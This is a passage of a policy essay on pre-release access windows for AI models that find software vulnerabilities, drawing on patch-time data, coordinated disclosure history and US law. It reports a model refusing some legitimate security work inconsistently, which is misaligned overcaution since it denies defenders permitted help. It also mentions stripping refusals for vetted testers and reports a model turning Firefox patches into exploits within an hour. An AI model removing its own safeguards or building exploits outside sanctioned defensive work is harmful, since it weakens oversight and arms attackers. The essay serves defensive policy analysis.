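The wolfSSL maintainers had released their fix by 22 May. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Meanwhile, the maker of a router that uses wolfSSL has to add the new version to its own software, test it and publish an update, which the router's owner then has to install.

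This last step can take longer than all the others together. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), from a company that sells security software, follows a flaw in WinRAR, a program for opening compressed files. Attackers had an exploit 110 days before the flaw became public. The average organisation then took 137 days to fix it, and about 15% of vulnerable systems still had the flaw a year later. For a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, which runs network equipment, the median time to fix was 232 days. AI doesn't help much when a hospital has to wait weeks for a chance to restart a device, or when an old machine runs software that its maker no longer updates.

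### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing is the best evidence of what defenders can do with early access, but it involved a closed model, and Anthropic could extend the early period whenever fixes ran late.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical. Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with a false-positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than human testers'. These counts don't show how many flaws were fixed, but Cloudflare says it fixed the confirmed ones that needed action. It runs much of the affected software on its own servers, so it doesn't have to wait for millions of customers to install updates.

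Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Because Firefox has several layers of defence, an attacker usually needs to combine flaws to take over the browser, even when one is rated high. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and few volunteer projects could find that many in a month.

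The results for open-source software show how much work remains after discovery. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts what its own scans with Mythos Preview and other Claude models found between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
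| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidate bugs they reviewed, so most candidates are probably real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked it to. It knows of many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

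Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November. In May, they had patched 14% of the serious ones (75 out of 530). Anthropic said at the time that it expected many more patches soon, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period. The number of patches has grown, but so has the number of reports. Garrity also found that, about five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Unannounced fixes may explain some of the difference.

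Companies that own their code do much better at patching it. In three weeks, business customers of an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that enterprises can fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. For volunteer-run projects, paying a maintainer for a month might protect more people than giving that maintainer a better model.

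None of these results measures what early access added, because Glasswing had no control group. Mozilla went from 22 fixes in Firefox 148, found with Claude Opus 4.6, to 271 in Firefox 150, but the increase can't be attributed to the change of model alone because Mozilla was also improving its search system and putting far more people to work on the problem. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system as Mythos Preview, and they found "a fair number" of the same bugs but were worse at combining small flaws into a working attack. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Cloudflare's account is more convincing because the company tried the models side by side, though it doesn't give the numbers.

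A developer with more applicants than places could easily run a better test by choosing among equally qualified defenders at random, then counting the fixes each group had released and installed by publication day. It could also give the defenders without access a public model and the same budget, to separate the benefit of the new model from the benefit of searching harder for flaws.

### How long a window would have to be

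Suppose defenders need 20 days to find a flaw and release a patch, and owners then install it at a steady rate. After *t* days, the share of machines protected is zero up to day 20, and from then on it is

1 − e^(−(t − 20)/30)

The formula gives 0% at 14 days, 28% at 30 days and 90% at 90 days. The 20 days, the 30 in the formula and the steady rate are all assumptions. The 20-day figure is plausible but optimistic, since it allows two weeks for the patch and six days for everything before it.

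Measured patching times can replace the other two. Qualys tracked critical flaws on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In 2025, 85% of vulnerable machines were still unpatched when CISA listed a flaw, 63% a week later, 33% after 21 days and 12% after 90. Most flaws are less urgent than these, and organisations fix them more slowly. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which uses older data from more than 500 firms, puts the time to fix half of all flaws at 159 days. In another older study, SecurityScorecard found that the median for internet-facing systems was 270 days in utilities and 426 in finance.

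The table still assumes that a patch takes 20 days and applies each patching speed from then on. The second row excludes machines that already had the patch when CISA listed the flaw, and its values between the measured points are estimates. The last two rows assume a steady rate.

| Share of machines protected after | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed curve | 0% | 28% | 74% | 90% |
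| Flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 0% | 35% | 71% | 81% |
| Flaws of all kinds | 0% | 4% | 16% | 26% |
| Utilities' internet-facing flaws | 0% | 3% | 10% | 16% |

The assumed curve is realistic for flaws that organisations treat as emergencies. But a flaw that a defender finds during a window isn't on CISA's list, because no attacker is known to have used it. Unless somebody tells operators to hurry, they will probably treat it like any other flaw, and a 30-day window will protect about 4% of machines instead of 35%. Telling operators which patches to install first may therefore help more than adding a few weeks to the window.

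That only works for a limited number of patches. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known-exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before (CyberScoop). The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. These data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, blames the volume of work. Qualys's count of known-exploited flaws, which counts each affected machine separately, rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years, although organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a reason to call manual patching hopeless, but the trend suggests that a thousand urgent patches arriving at once would mostly delay other urgent patches.

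Every entry in the 14-day column is zero because the patch doesn't exist yet at that point. Some people in industry wanted the US window to be 14 days. That could still help a company like Cloudflare, which can repair its own servers quickly, but would do little for anyone who has to wait for someone else's patch.

Operators that can't patch in time have other options. Cloudflare recommends defences that stop attackers from reaching a flaw, and designs that keep an intruder in one part of a system from moving to the rest. Mozilla has shown that such defences can work well. After researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's protections by one route, Mozilla changed the design to close the route altogether, without using the new models. It later found in its logs that AI models had tried the same route many times and failed.

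New models also arrive faster than organisations can install the fixes from the last one. According to a tracker cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases was 49 days in the first half of 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. Even if organisations patched as quickly as they do for flaws known to be exploited, about a third of machines would still lack a patch from one window when the next model came out. The Foundation for American Innovation warns against mistaking a 30-day window for lasting readiness.

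### Whether the open-model lag already gives defenders time

A window for an open-weight model adds little if defenders have already had an equally capable closed model for months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for two Chinese models. Interconnects suggested 6 to 18 months. Even the shortest of these estimates, four months, is four times as long as the US window.

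On the assumed curve, defenders who started work when the closed model came out would have protected 96% of machines after 120 days. A further 30-day window would raise this to just under 99%, a much smaller gain than the 28% of machines it would protect if defenders started from nothing.

The result is different for flaws that organisations patch slowly. At the 159-day rate, defenders would have protected 35% of machines after 120 days and 43% after 150. The window adds eight percentage points here, compared with four when defenders start from nothing. This is because defenders have already written the patches and can spend every extra day installing them. But they don't need access to the open-weight model for this, since a public warning that a capable model will be available on a certain date would give operators the same time.

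The open-weight model might find flaws that the closed one missed. Defenders could check this in the first week by running it on code they have already searched with the best closed model. If it finds almost nothing new, the developer has less reason to worry about publishing. If it finds hundreds of serious flaws, the lag hasn't protected anyone from those, and defenders need more than the full 20 days.

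All of this assumes that defenders could use the closed model, but Anthropic announced its wider tiers only six months after it started Glasswing. If an open model had matched Mythos Preview after four months, defenders outside the programme would have got the open model two months before those tiers opened, with no head start on attackers. Cloudflare's comparison suggests that less restricted models would have narrowed this gap somewhat.

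Cost excludes other defenders. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a participant's credits run out. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) A hypothetical thorough search of a large program, using 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens, would cost $75,000 with Mythos Preview. It would cost about $1,050 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at the prices R&D World reported in June, though the cheaper model may well find fewer flaws. Some volunteer projects will only be able to afford a thorough search after a capable open model comes out, when attackers have it too. An open-weight developer could help them by running searches at its own expense during the window.

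Refusals also waste defenders' time. The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare used lacked the extra safeguards in Anthropic's public models, but it still refused some legitimate work. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then complied after an unrelated change to the project's set-up. It also confirmed several serious memory bugs in another case, then refused to write an exploit to demonstrate them. An open-weight developer can avoid this by giving vetted defenders a version without refusals.

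The lag gives no protection when an open model takes the lead. Kimi K3's success on a frontend coding leaderboard is weak evidence of its ability to find security flaws, but an open model could take the lead there too. Nobody outside its developer would have used an equally capable model before, so the window would be the defenders' entire head start. At the pace for known-exploited flaws, a 30-day window would then protect 35% of machines, and a 90-day window would protect 81%. A sensible policy would set the length of the window by how far a model exceeds those defenders can already use, with a short window or none for a model that only matches them.

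### Biological misuse, where there is no patch

Nobody can fix the human body's weaknesses the way a software maker fixes a flaw in a program. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and that was exceptionally fast. A window of 30 or even 90 days would be too short to develop a vaccine against a new threat, let alone distribute it. Amodei's worry that biological defence is slow therefore applies to any window a developer is likely to accept.

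Early access could still help some defenders, such as companies that make DNA to order. These companies often screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences. During a window, they could check whether the model helps a customer disguise a dangerous order, and update their screening software if it does. This is the closest thing biology has to a software patch, and many of the same questions apply, such as how long the update takes to write and how many companies install it. The update also wouldn't stop a buyer who goes to a company that doesn't screen.

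Public health laboratories could check whether their tests would still detect the altered viruses or bacteria that a model might help somebody make. They could probably start within weeks, but new test kits would take longer to reach hospitals. Stockpiles of masks and better ventilation would help against almost any airborne disease, including natural ones, so governments have no reason to wait for a consultation window before paying for them.

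Sharing what the testers learn is also more dangerous in biology than in software. A detailed report of a browser flaw is mostly harmless once users install the fix, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. An early-access window for biology should therefore include far fewer people than Glasswing did. Testers could report how much the model improved a novice's performance and share specific designs only with the few people who need them to update a screening system.

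The most useful outcome might be a change to the model. If testers find that it gives a novice serious help, the developer can retrain it without some of the dangerous material, check whether a little further training brings the skill back, and release the weights later. The developer can also keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service. According to R&D World, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns. A host can keep such limits for as long as it likes.

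## How the window compares with coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Most people who find software flaws now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and making it public later. A pre-release window for AI models would also give warning before publication, and the 90 days in the May draft of Executive Order 14409 match the best-known disclosure deadline. But coordinated disclosure depends on somebody being able to repair the flaw, and an AI model may expose flaws in thousands of products whose makers don't yet know they have anything to repair.

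### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that several Linux systems include.

1. The finder sends a private report to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the code. The report usually gives a date on which the finder will publish.
2. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, this centre at Carnegie Mellon University tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case, and then contacts the vendor itself.
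3. During the embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it private while the vendor writes and tests a patch.
4. Shortly before publication, the finder or vendor may tell the Linux distributors, who need a few days to add the patch to their own systems.
5. The vendor releases the patch, the finder publishes the details, and users install the update.

The deadlines vary a lot. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, the same limit that CERT/CC (2000) announced. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, currently allows 90 days but will cut this in two steps, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The distributors' private mailing list allows far less time. In *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, Openwall asks reporters to consider telling the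 maintainers first, so that a fix is ready when the distributors hear about the flaw.

| Who sets the deadline | Days from report to publication | If there is no patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Publishes anyway, with exceptions for unusual cases |
| Project Zero | 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | Publishes anyway |
| Linux distributors' list | 14 at most, preferably under 7 | The embargo still ends |

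### Why the finder controls the date

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to disclose vulnerabilities. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). A vendor pays for a patch immediately, while its customers bear most of the harm from an attack, so a vendor that controls the disclosure date has reason to keep postponing it. If the researcher who found the flaw controls the date, the vendor can still be late with the patch, but the public will know that the flaw is unpatched.

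By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under its 90-day deadline, counting fixes that arrived during a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began, vendors fixed about 85% within 90 days. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, which made its threat to publish believable.

Project Zero has now dropped the grace period, along with a rule that gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details came out. It was finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and could no longer manage the arguments with vendors over whether each one was fixed. It also thinks secrecy protects users less than it used to, because an attacker with a language model is more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo.

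Some organizations are shortening their disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws that its models find and 45 for the rest, down from 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, moved from 90 days to 30 in August because most of its maintainers who fix a flaw during the embargo do so in the first 30 days anyway, according to Coopersmith's *Re* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines open-ended because the company's models might find more complex bugs.

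There is decent evidence that vulnerabilities don't stay secret as long as they used to. According to its *Expanding Transparency*, Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though an overall rise in reports would also produce more duplicates. VulnCheck, a security company, found that maintainers had patched 18 of Anthropic's published findings before Anthropic reported them. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how a five-day embargo on a flaw named Dirty Frag broke within hours. Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, wrote in April that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable and stop bothering with embargoes. Coopersmith noted that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree.

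Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones that had no deadline.

### What studies of deadlines have measured

The best evidence that publication speeds up patching dates from 2010. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure changed the time vendors took to release a patch. Once a flaw was public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, it has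 a 45% chance of finishing within 60 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the 60-day chance rises to 78%. The flaws published early weren't chosen at random, so differences between flaws may explain part of the effect.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), a companion theory paper, explains why a deadline should help. In its model, the vendor patches later than would be best for society, and a planner can shorten the protected period to speed up the patch. More time also doesn't always produce a better patch.

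Project Zero's own figures are consistent with this. Vendors took 52 days on average to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so vendors may have improved for other reasons. In 2020, Project Zero began publishing at 90 days even when the patch came early, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give users more time. It saw no significant shift in how long patches took, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*. The current rule has the same design, so any improvement will probably have to come from the shorter deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

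Publishing a patch also carries a risk. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied recorded attacks and found that patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks on it, which then declined. Attackers can now react much faster. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first within an hour of the patch becoming available. The Firefox version containing that fix was still 18 days from release, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026).

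All these studies concern vendors who knew which flaw they had to fix. A software maker that hasn't used a model doesn't face the same pressure from the model's publication date, because it can't tell whether the model will find a few flaws in its product or hundreds. It may hire more staff or do nothing, and these studies are little help in predicting which.

### Six differences

| | A software flaw | An open-weight model before release |
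|---|---|---|
| What is secret | The details of one known flaw | The weights, plus every flaw that testers find with them |
| Who can fix it | Usually one vendor | The makers of all the affected software; the developer can change only the model |
| Whether a fix exists | Not at first, but the vendor knows what to repair | Only for flaws that somebody has already found and patched |
| How many must be told | One vendor, then perhaps a few dozen distributors | Possibly thousands of organisations |
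| What ends the secrecy | A patch, a deadline, a leak or another finder | Publication, a leak, or an equally capable public model |
| Who decides | The finder, often after talking to the vendor | The developer, if the window is voluntary |

The first difference makes a model much harder to protect with embargoes. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated that 20% of the Android flaws in their data were rediscovered within 90 days. If ten flaws each have an independent 20% chance of rediscovery, the chance that all ten stay private is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A model can easily find thousands. Anthropic says it had reported flaws to 680 open-source projects by November.

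Publishing the weights also makes every flaw still under embargo far easier to rediscover, because anyone can then run the same search. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a 30-day window and each report has a 90-day deadline, the average flaw has 75 days of embargo left on publication day. With a 30-day deadline, it has 15 days left. A vendor that schedules its patch for day 89 can meet the finder's deadline and still leave its customers exposed for two months. Reports of flaws found with an unreleased open-weight model should therefore give the model's publication date as well as the finder's deadline.

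The last difference is who wants delay. In ordinary disclosure, the vendor benefits from a longer embargo, so the finder sets the deadline. In a model window, the developer usually wants to publish, while the government and its partners may want more time. Letting the developer control the publication date therefore limits delay, as a finder's deadline does. Giving the government control of the date would recreate the problem of delay that Project Zero had with vendors.

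### What happened when only some people were told

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. Google's engineers had a patch by 21 March 2014, according to a *Sydney Morning Herald* timeline. Google told OpenSSL on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 7 April. The security company Cloudflare got an early warning and fixed its servers before the flaw became public, but Amazon Web Services and Yahoo got no early warning.

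OpenSSL had planned to disclose the flaw on 9 April, but it moved the date forward because a Finnish company, Codenomicon, had found the flaw independently. Organisations that had not been told in advance then had to patch while attackers were already trying to exploit it. The social insurance numbers of about 900 people were stolen from Canada's tax agency.

Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable to Heartbleed. They also ran an experiment on notification, which is missing for model windows. They emailed one group of owners whose servers were still unpatched weeks later and compared it with a group they had not yet contacted. In the notified group 39.5% patched, compared with 26.8% in the other. A warning with instructions raised patching by almost half, even though the flaw had been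 widely reported. This supports telling operators directly what to install during a window instead of relying on them to notice.

Spectre and Meltdown were harder to handle because they came from the design of processors in most of the world's computers. Google's researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the embargo lasted 216 days. Chip makers, cloud companies and operating-system developers used the time to redesign some basic parts of their software. Journalists worked out roughly what was happening from public changes to Linux, and the companies disclosed the flaws on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned.

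The choice of whom to tell early caused a lot of anger. OpenBSD's developers learned of the flaws when the public did, and their leader, Theo de Raadt, complained that only the biggest companies had received a warning. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told customers including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. Intel told Congress it had not informed US-CERT, the government's cyber-response team, because it knew of no attacks using the flaws. At a Senate hearing that July, Senator Maggie Hassan called it troubling that the companies had known for six months before the Department of Homeland Security did.

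The complaint was reasonable, since the government runs a huge number of the affected computers and could have prepared for the updates. But officials could not have written the processor patches, and every additional recipient made a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports beyond the vendor because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. Executive Order 14409 puts the government ahead of the companies that could write patches, which reverses the sequence followed for Spectre and Meltdown.

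Even this long embargo needed some luck. The distributors' list has a 14-day limit, which would have been far too short for these flaws. The list's founder, Solar Designer (2023), conceded in *Re* that this is true of processor flaws in general, and he was glad that almost nobody had brought such cases to the list.

### China's rule on reporting flaws to the state

Telling a government early is riskier when the government also carries out attacks. Since 1 September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required companies that provide network products in China to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Few vendors can write a patch in two days, so the ministry will usually have the details while the flaw can still be exploited. The regulation also restricts publication before a patch exists and forbids giving unpublished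 details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report, that the ministry shares these vulnerability reports with China's national cyber-response centre, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that runs hacking operations. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* said that a rise in previously unknown exploits used by Chinese state hackers was likely connected to the rule. This evidence is suggestive but not proof, because Microsoft could not show which exploits began as mandatory reports, and Chinese hackers were also getting better at finding flaws on their own.

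A case from the rule's first months shows how it changes incentives. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging library, and reported it to the library's maintainers in November 2021, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

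A model window could unintentionally send vulnerability reports into this system. If a company that sells routers in China gets early access and finds a flaw in its own router, it may have to tell the Chinese ministry within two days, long before it can ship a patch. Developers should ask potential partners about such duties before choosing them. Excluding every company that does business in China would rule out many of the companies whose software most needs fixing.

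### The American version of the conflict

The United States doesn't require private companies to hand over flaws like this, but its agencies find and buy flaws themselves and sometimes keep them for spying. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw. "Equities" means the competing interests of agencies that defend networks and agencies that break into them.

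Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency submits a newly discovered flaw to a secretariat at the NSA. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they disagree, they have seven more business days to resolve the dispute before a review board takes over. The board weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it tries to tell the vendor within seven business days.

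These steps take 20 business days, or about four weeks, if there is no contested vote. A flaw that government testers submitted on day 2 of a 30-day window could reach the vendor on day 30. A model that finds thousands of flaws would also overwhelm the process, because officials discuss flaws one at a time. US intelligence officials reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but did not say how many the agencies withheld.

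Keeping flaws secret has led to harm before. The NSA reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after the tool had been stolen. In May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

Agencies defend keeping some flaws partly on the grounds that others are unlikely to find them. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined about 200 flaws from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. This is much lower than the estimate by Herr and colleagues, probably because a stockpile contains flaws that have already stayed hidden for some time. Neither number applies to a flaw found with a model that everyone will soon have. Once the weights are public, a foreign intelligence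 service can run the same model on the same code, so an agency has less reason to keep such a flaw for years.

The government has more reason to use the flaw at once, though. For up to 30 days it may have a tool that its targets can't use to check their own systems, and each flaw it reports to a vendor closes off a possible way into those systems. Agencies would also benefit from a longer window. The NSA faces this conflict because it decides which models count as covered, runs the secretariat that handles flaws, and spies on foreign networks. It also does defensive work. In July it joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on how vendors should receive flaw reports, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

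The order doesn't settle which role comes first. It makes the government's access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", which could include a ban on using the model for attacks, but the Federal Register text doesn't specify them. A badly drafted contract to protect a developer's secrets could also keep flaws in other companies' software out of the normal review, because the 2017 charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with private partners that limit disclosure. The order's clearinghouse could report flaws to vendors, but the order doesn't require testers to send it everything they find. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed the clearinghouse's procedures for handling flaws among the questions the order left open.

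Press accounts of the window don't describe any agency using its access for attacks. The conflict of interest would still discourage developers from sharing a model and give foreign partners good reason to distrust the results. Agencies could remove most of this conflict by telling vendors about every flaw they find through pre-release access, without an equities review to decide whether to keep any secret.

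### What a model window can borrow

The fixed deadline used in coordinated vulnerability disclosure would also work well for a pre-release window. Project Zero stopped deciding whether each bug was fixed because there were too many to argue about, and a window that ended only when defenders were "ready" would require that judgement for thousands of products at once. Keeping exceptions rare matters as much as setting a date, because nobody would plan around the deadline if officials could extend half of all windows.

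Public notice is another disclosure practice that can be applied to model releases. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Google Project Zero tells the public about each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. A similar page for models could list the developer, the date early access began and the planned publication date. A hospital outside the early-access programme would then know when to have staff available for urgent updates. Some companies would object because competitors would also learn their launch dates.

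The distributors' list offers a better way to choose members than a secret register of trusted partners. An applicant must show that, for at least a year, it has released security fixes within ten days of flaws becoming public, because early warning does little for users if their distributor is slow to release fixes. Applications are discussed in public. Members may use what they learn only to protect their own users, and a member that causes a leak must report it immediately and investigate. These rules could all apply to defenders with early access to a model, except the ten-day requirement, which would exclude many of the hospitals and utilities that need help most.

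The embargo should also end when it stops protecting anyone. Members of the distributors' list no longer have to keep a flaw secret once others have published substantially all of it. Similarly, if a model's weights leak or somebody else publishes an equally capable model, keeping defenders waiting only helps attackers.

The threat to publish a flaw puts pressure on a vendor because the vendor can avoid the embarrassment by writing a patch. That reasoning doesn't carry over to model releases, where publishing on schedule punishes a small water company for the slowness of a supplier it has no control over. A model's developer also can't rely on Project Zero's argument that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm. That argument assumes an attacker still has to do a lot of skilled work to turn a bug report into a reliable attack, and a capable open-weight model can do much of that work.

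## Confidentiality and legal protection for what developers share

A developer that joins a pre-release window has to give officials and defenders information it would normally keep confidential. For an open-weight model, the weights are the most valuable item, but they need protection for the shortest time because the developer is about to publish them. Test results need protection for longer because they can cause the developer trouble for years.

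| What the developer shares | Harm if it gets out | How long it stays sensitive for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Thieves can run the model before defenders have patched, and rivals can copy it | Until publication |
| Test results | People harmed by the model can use them in a lawsuit, and regulators can use them to open a case | As long as anyone can still sue |
| Known weaknesses | Attackers learn how to hijack the model, or which software flaws it has found | Until users install a fix, which some never will |
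| Release plans | Rivals can move their own launches, and insiders can trade on the news | Until the announcement |

An official who knew a launch date could buy shares in the developer, or bet against a software company if the model had found many flaws in its products. US law already bans federal employees from trading on what they learn at work, but the temptation could be strong. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the August framework, notes that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing some of the largest public share offerings in history.

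Hosted access is the simplest way to protect model weights, because the government never receives a copy it could leak. But testers who want to fine-tune away a model's refusals usually need either the weights or a developer willing to do the training for them.

### What US law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information qualifies at least when a company customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Unpublished weights, test results and launch dates should pass this test. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that confidentiality terms will be critical for developers worried about public disclosure requests. A written promise from the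 agency would strengthen a claim to the exemption.

Exemption 4 protects information only against FOIA requests. It doesn't prevent a leak, block a court order or stop officials from using the information against the company that supplied it. Even under FOIA, it allows agencies to withhold records but doesn't require them to. An agency that plans to release a company's confidential information must generally warn the company first, and the company can then sue to stop the release.

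The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year. But the company can't sue under the act, so it depends on the government to prosecute one of its own employees. The act also doesn't cover a bank or software maker that gets the model as a trusted partner, so a developer has to bind its partners by contract.

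The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to a narrower kind of information. If a company voluntarily sends the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, and asks in writing for protection, FOIA doesn't apply to the submission. If the company acted in good faith, nobody can use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

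A report that a model can take over the pumps in a water plant would probably qualify for the act's protection. A general score on hacking tasks probably wouldn't, and neither would a report that went only to the NSA or the Treasury. The act also excludes information that a company submits as the basis for a licensing or permitting decision. If the consultation window became a licensing requirement, developers would have to submit information and could lose this protection for it.

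### A sharing law that is about to expire

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, known as CISA 2015, gives the most legal protection to a company that reports software flaws. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, and "defensive measures" against them. Nobody can sue a company for sharing this information in the way the act prescribes. The information is exempt from FOIA, sharing it doesn't waive trade-secret protection, and regulators generally can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities.

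A company that shares information with the government generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security to get the protection from lawsuits. The president can designate another agency to run an additional channel, but the act specifically excludes the NSA. A developer that sends its findings directly to the NSA's testers may therefore lack that protection.

The act was in force at the start of December 2026, but it expires after 11 December unless Congress renews it. It lapsed once before, for about six weeks in autumn 2025, according to Protect Democracy. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the bill that set the current expiry date. The bill became law on 2 September, according to The Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

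Information that companies shared before the act expired would stay protected. If a 30-day window opened on 1 December, the act would cover reports from the first 11 days, but not those from the other 19 unless Congress renewed it. A developer could reasonably hold back its findings until it knew whether Congress would do so, and defenders would then lose most of the window.

The administration's clearinghouse has the same problem. At the launch of Gold Eagle, a senior official acknowledged that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged" (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026).

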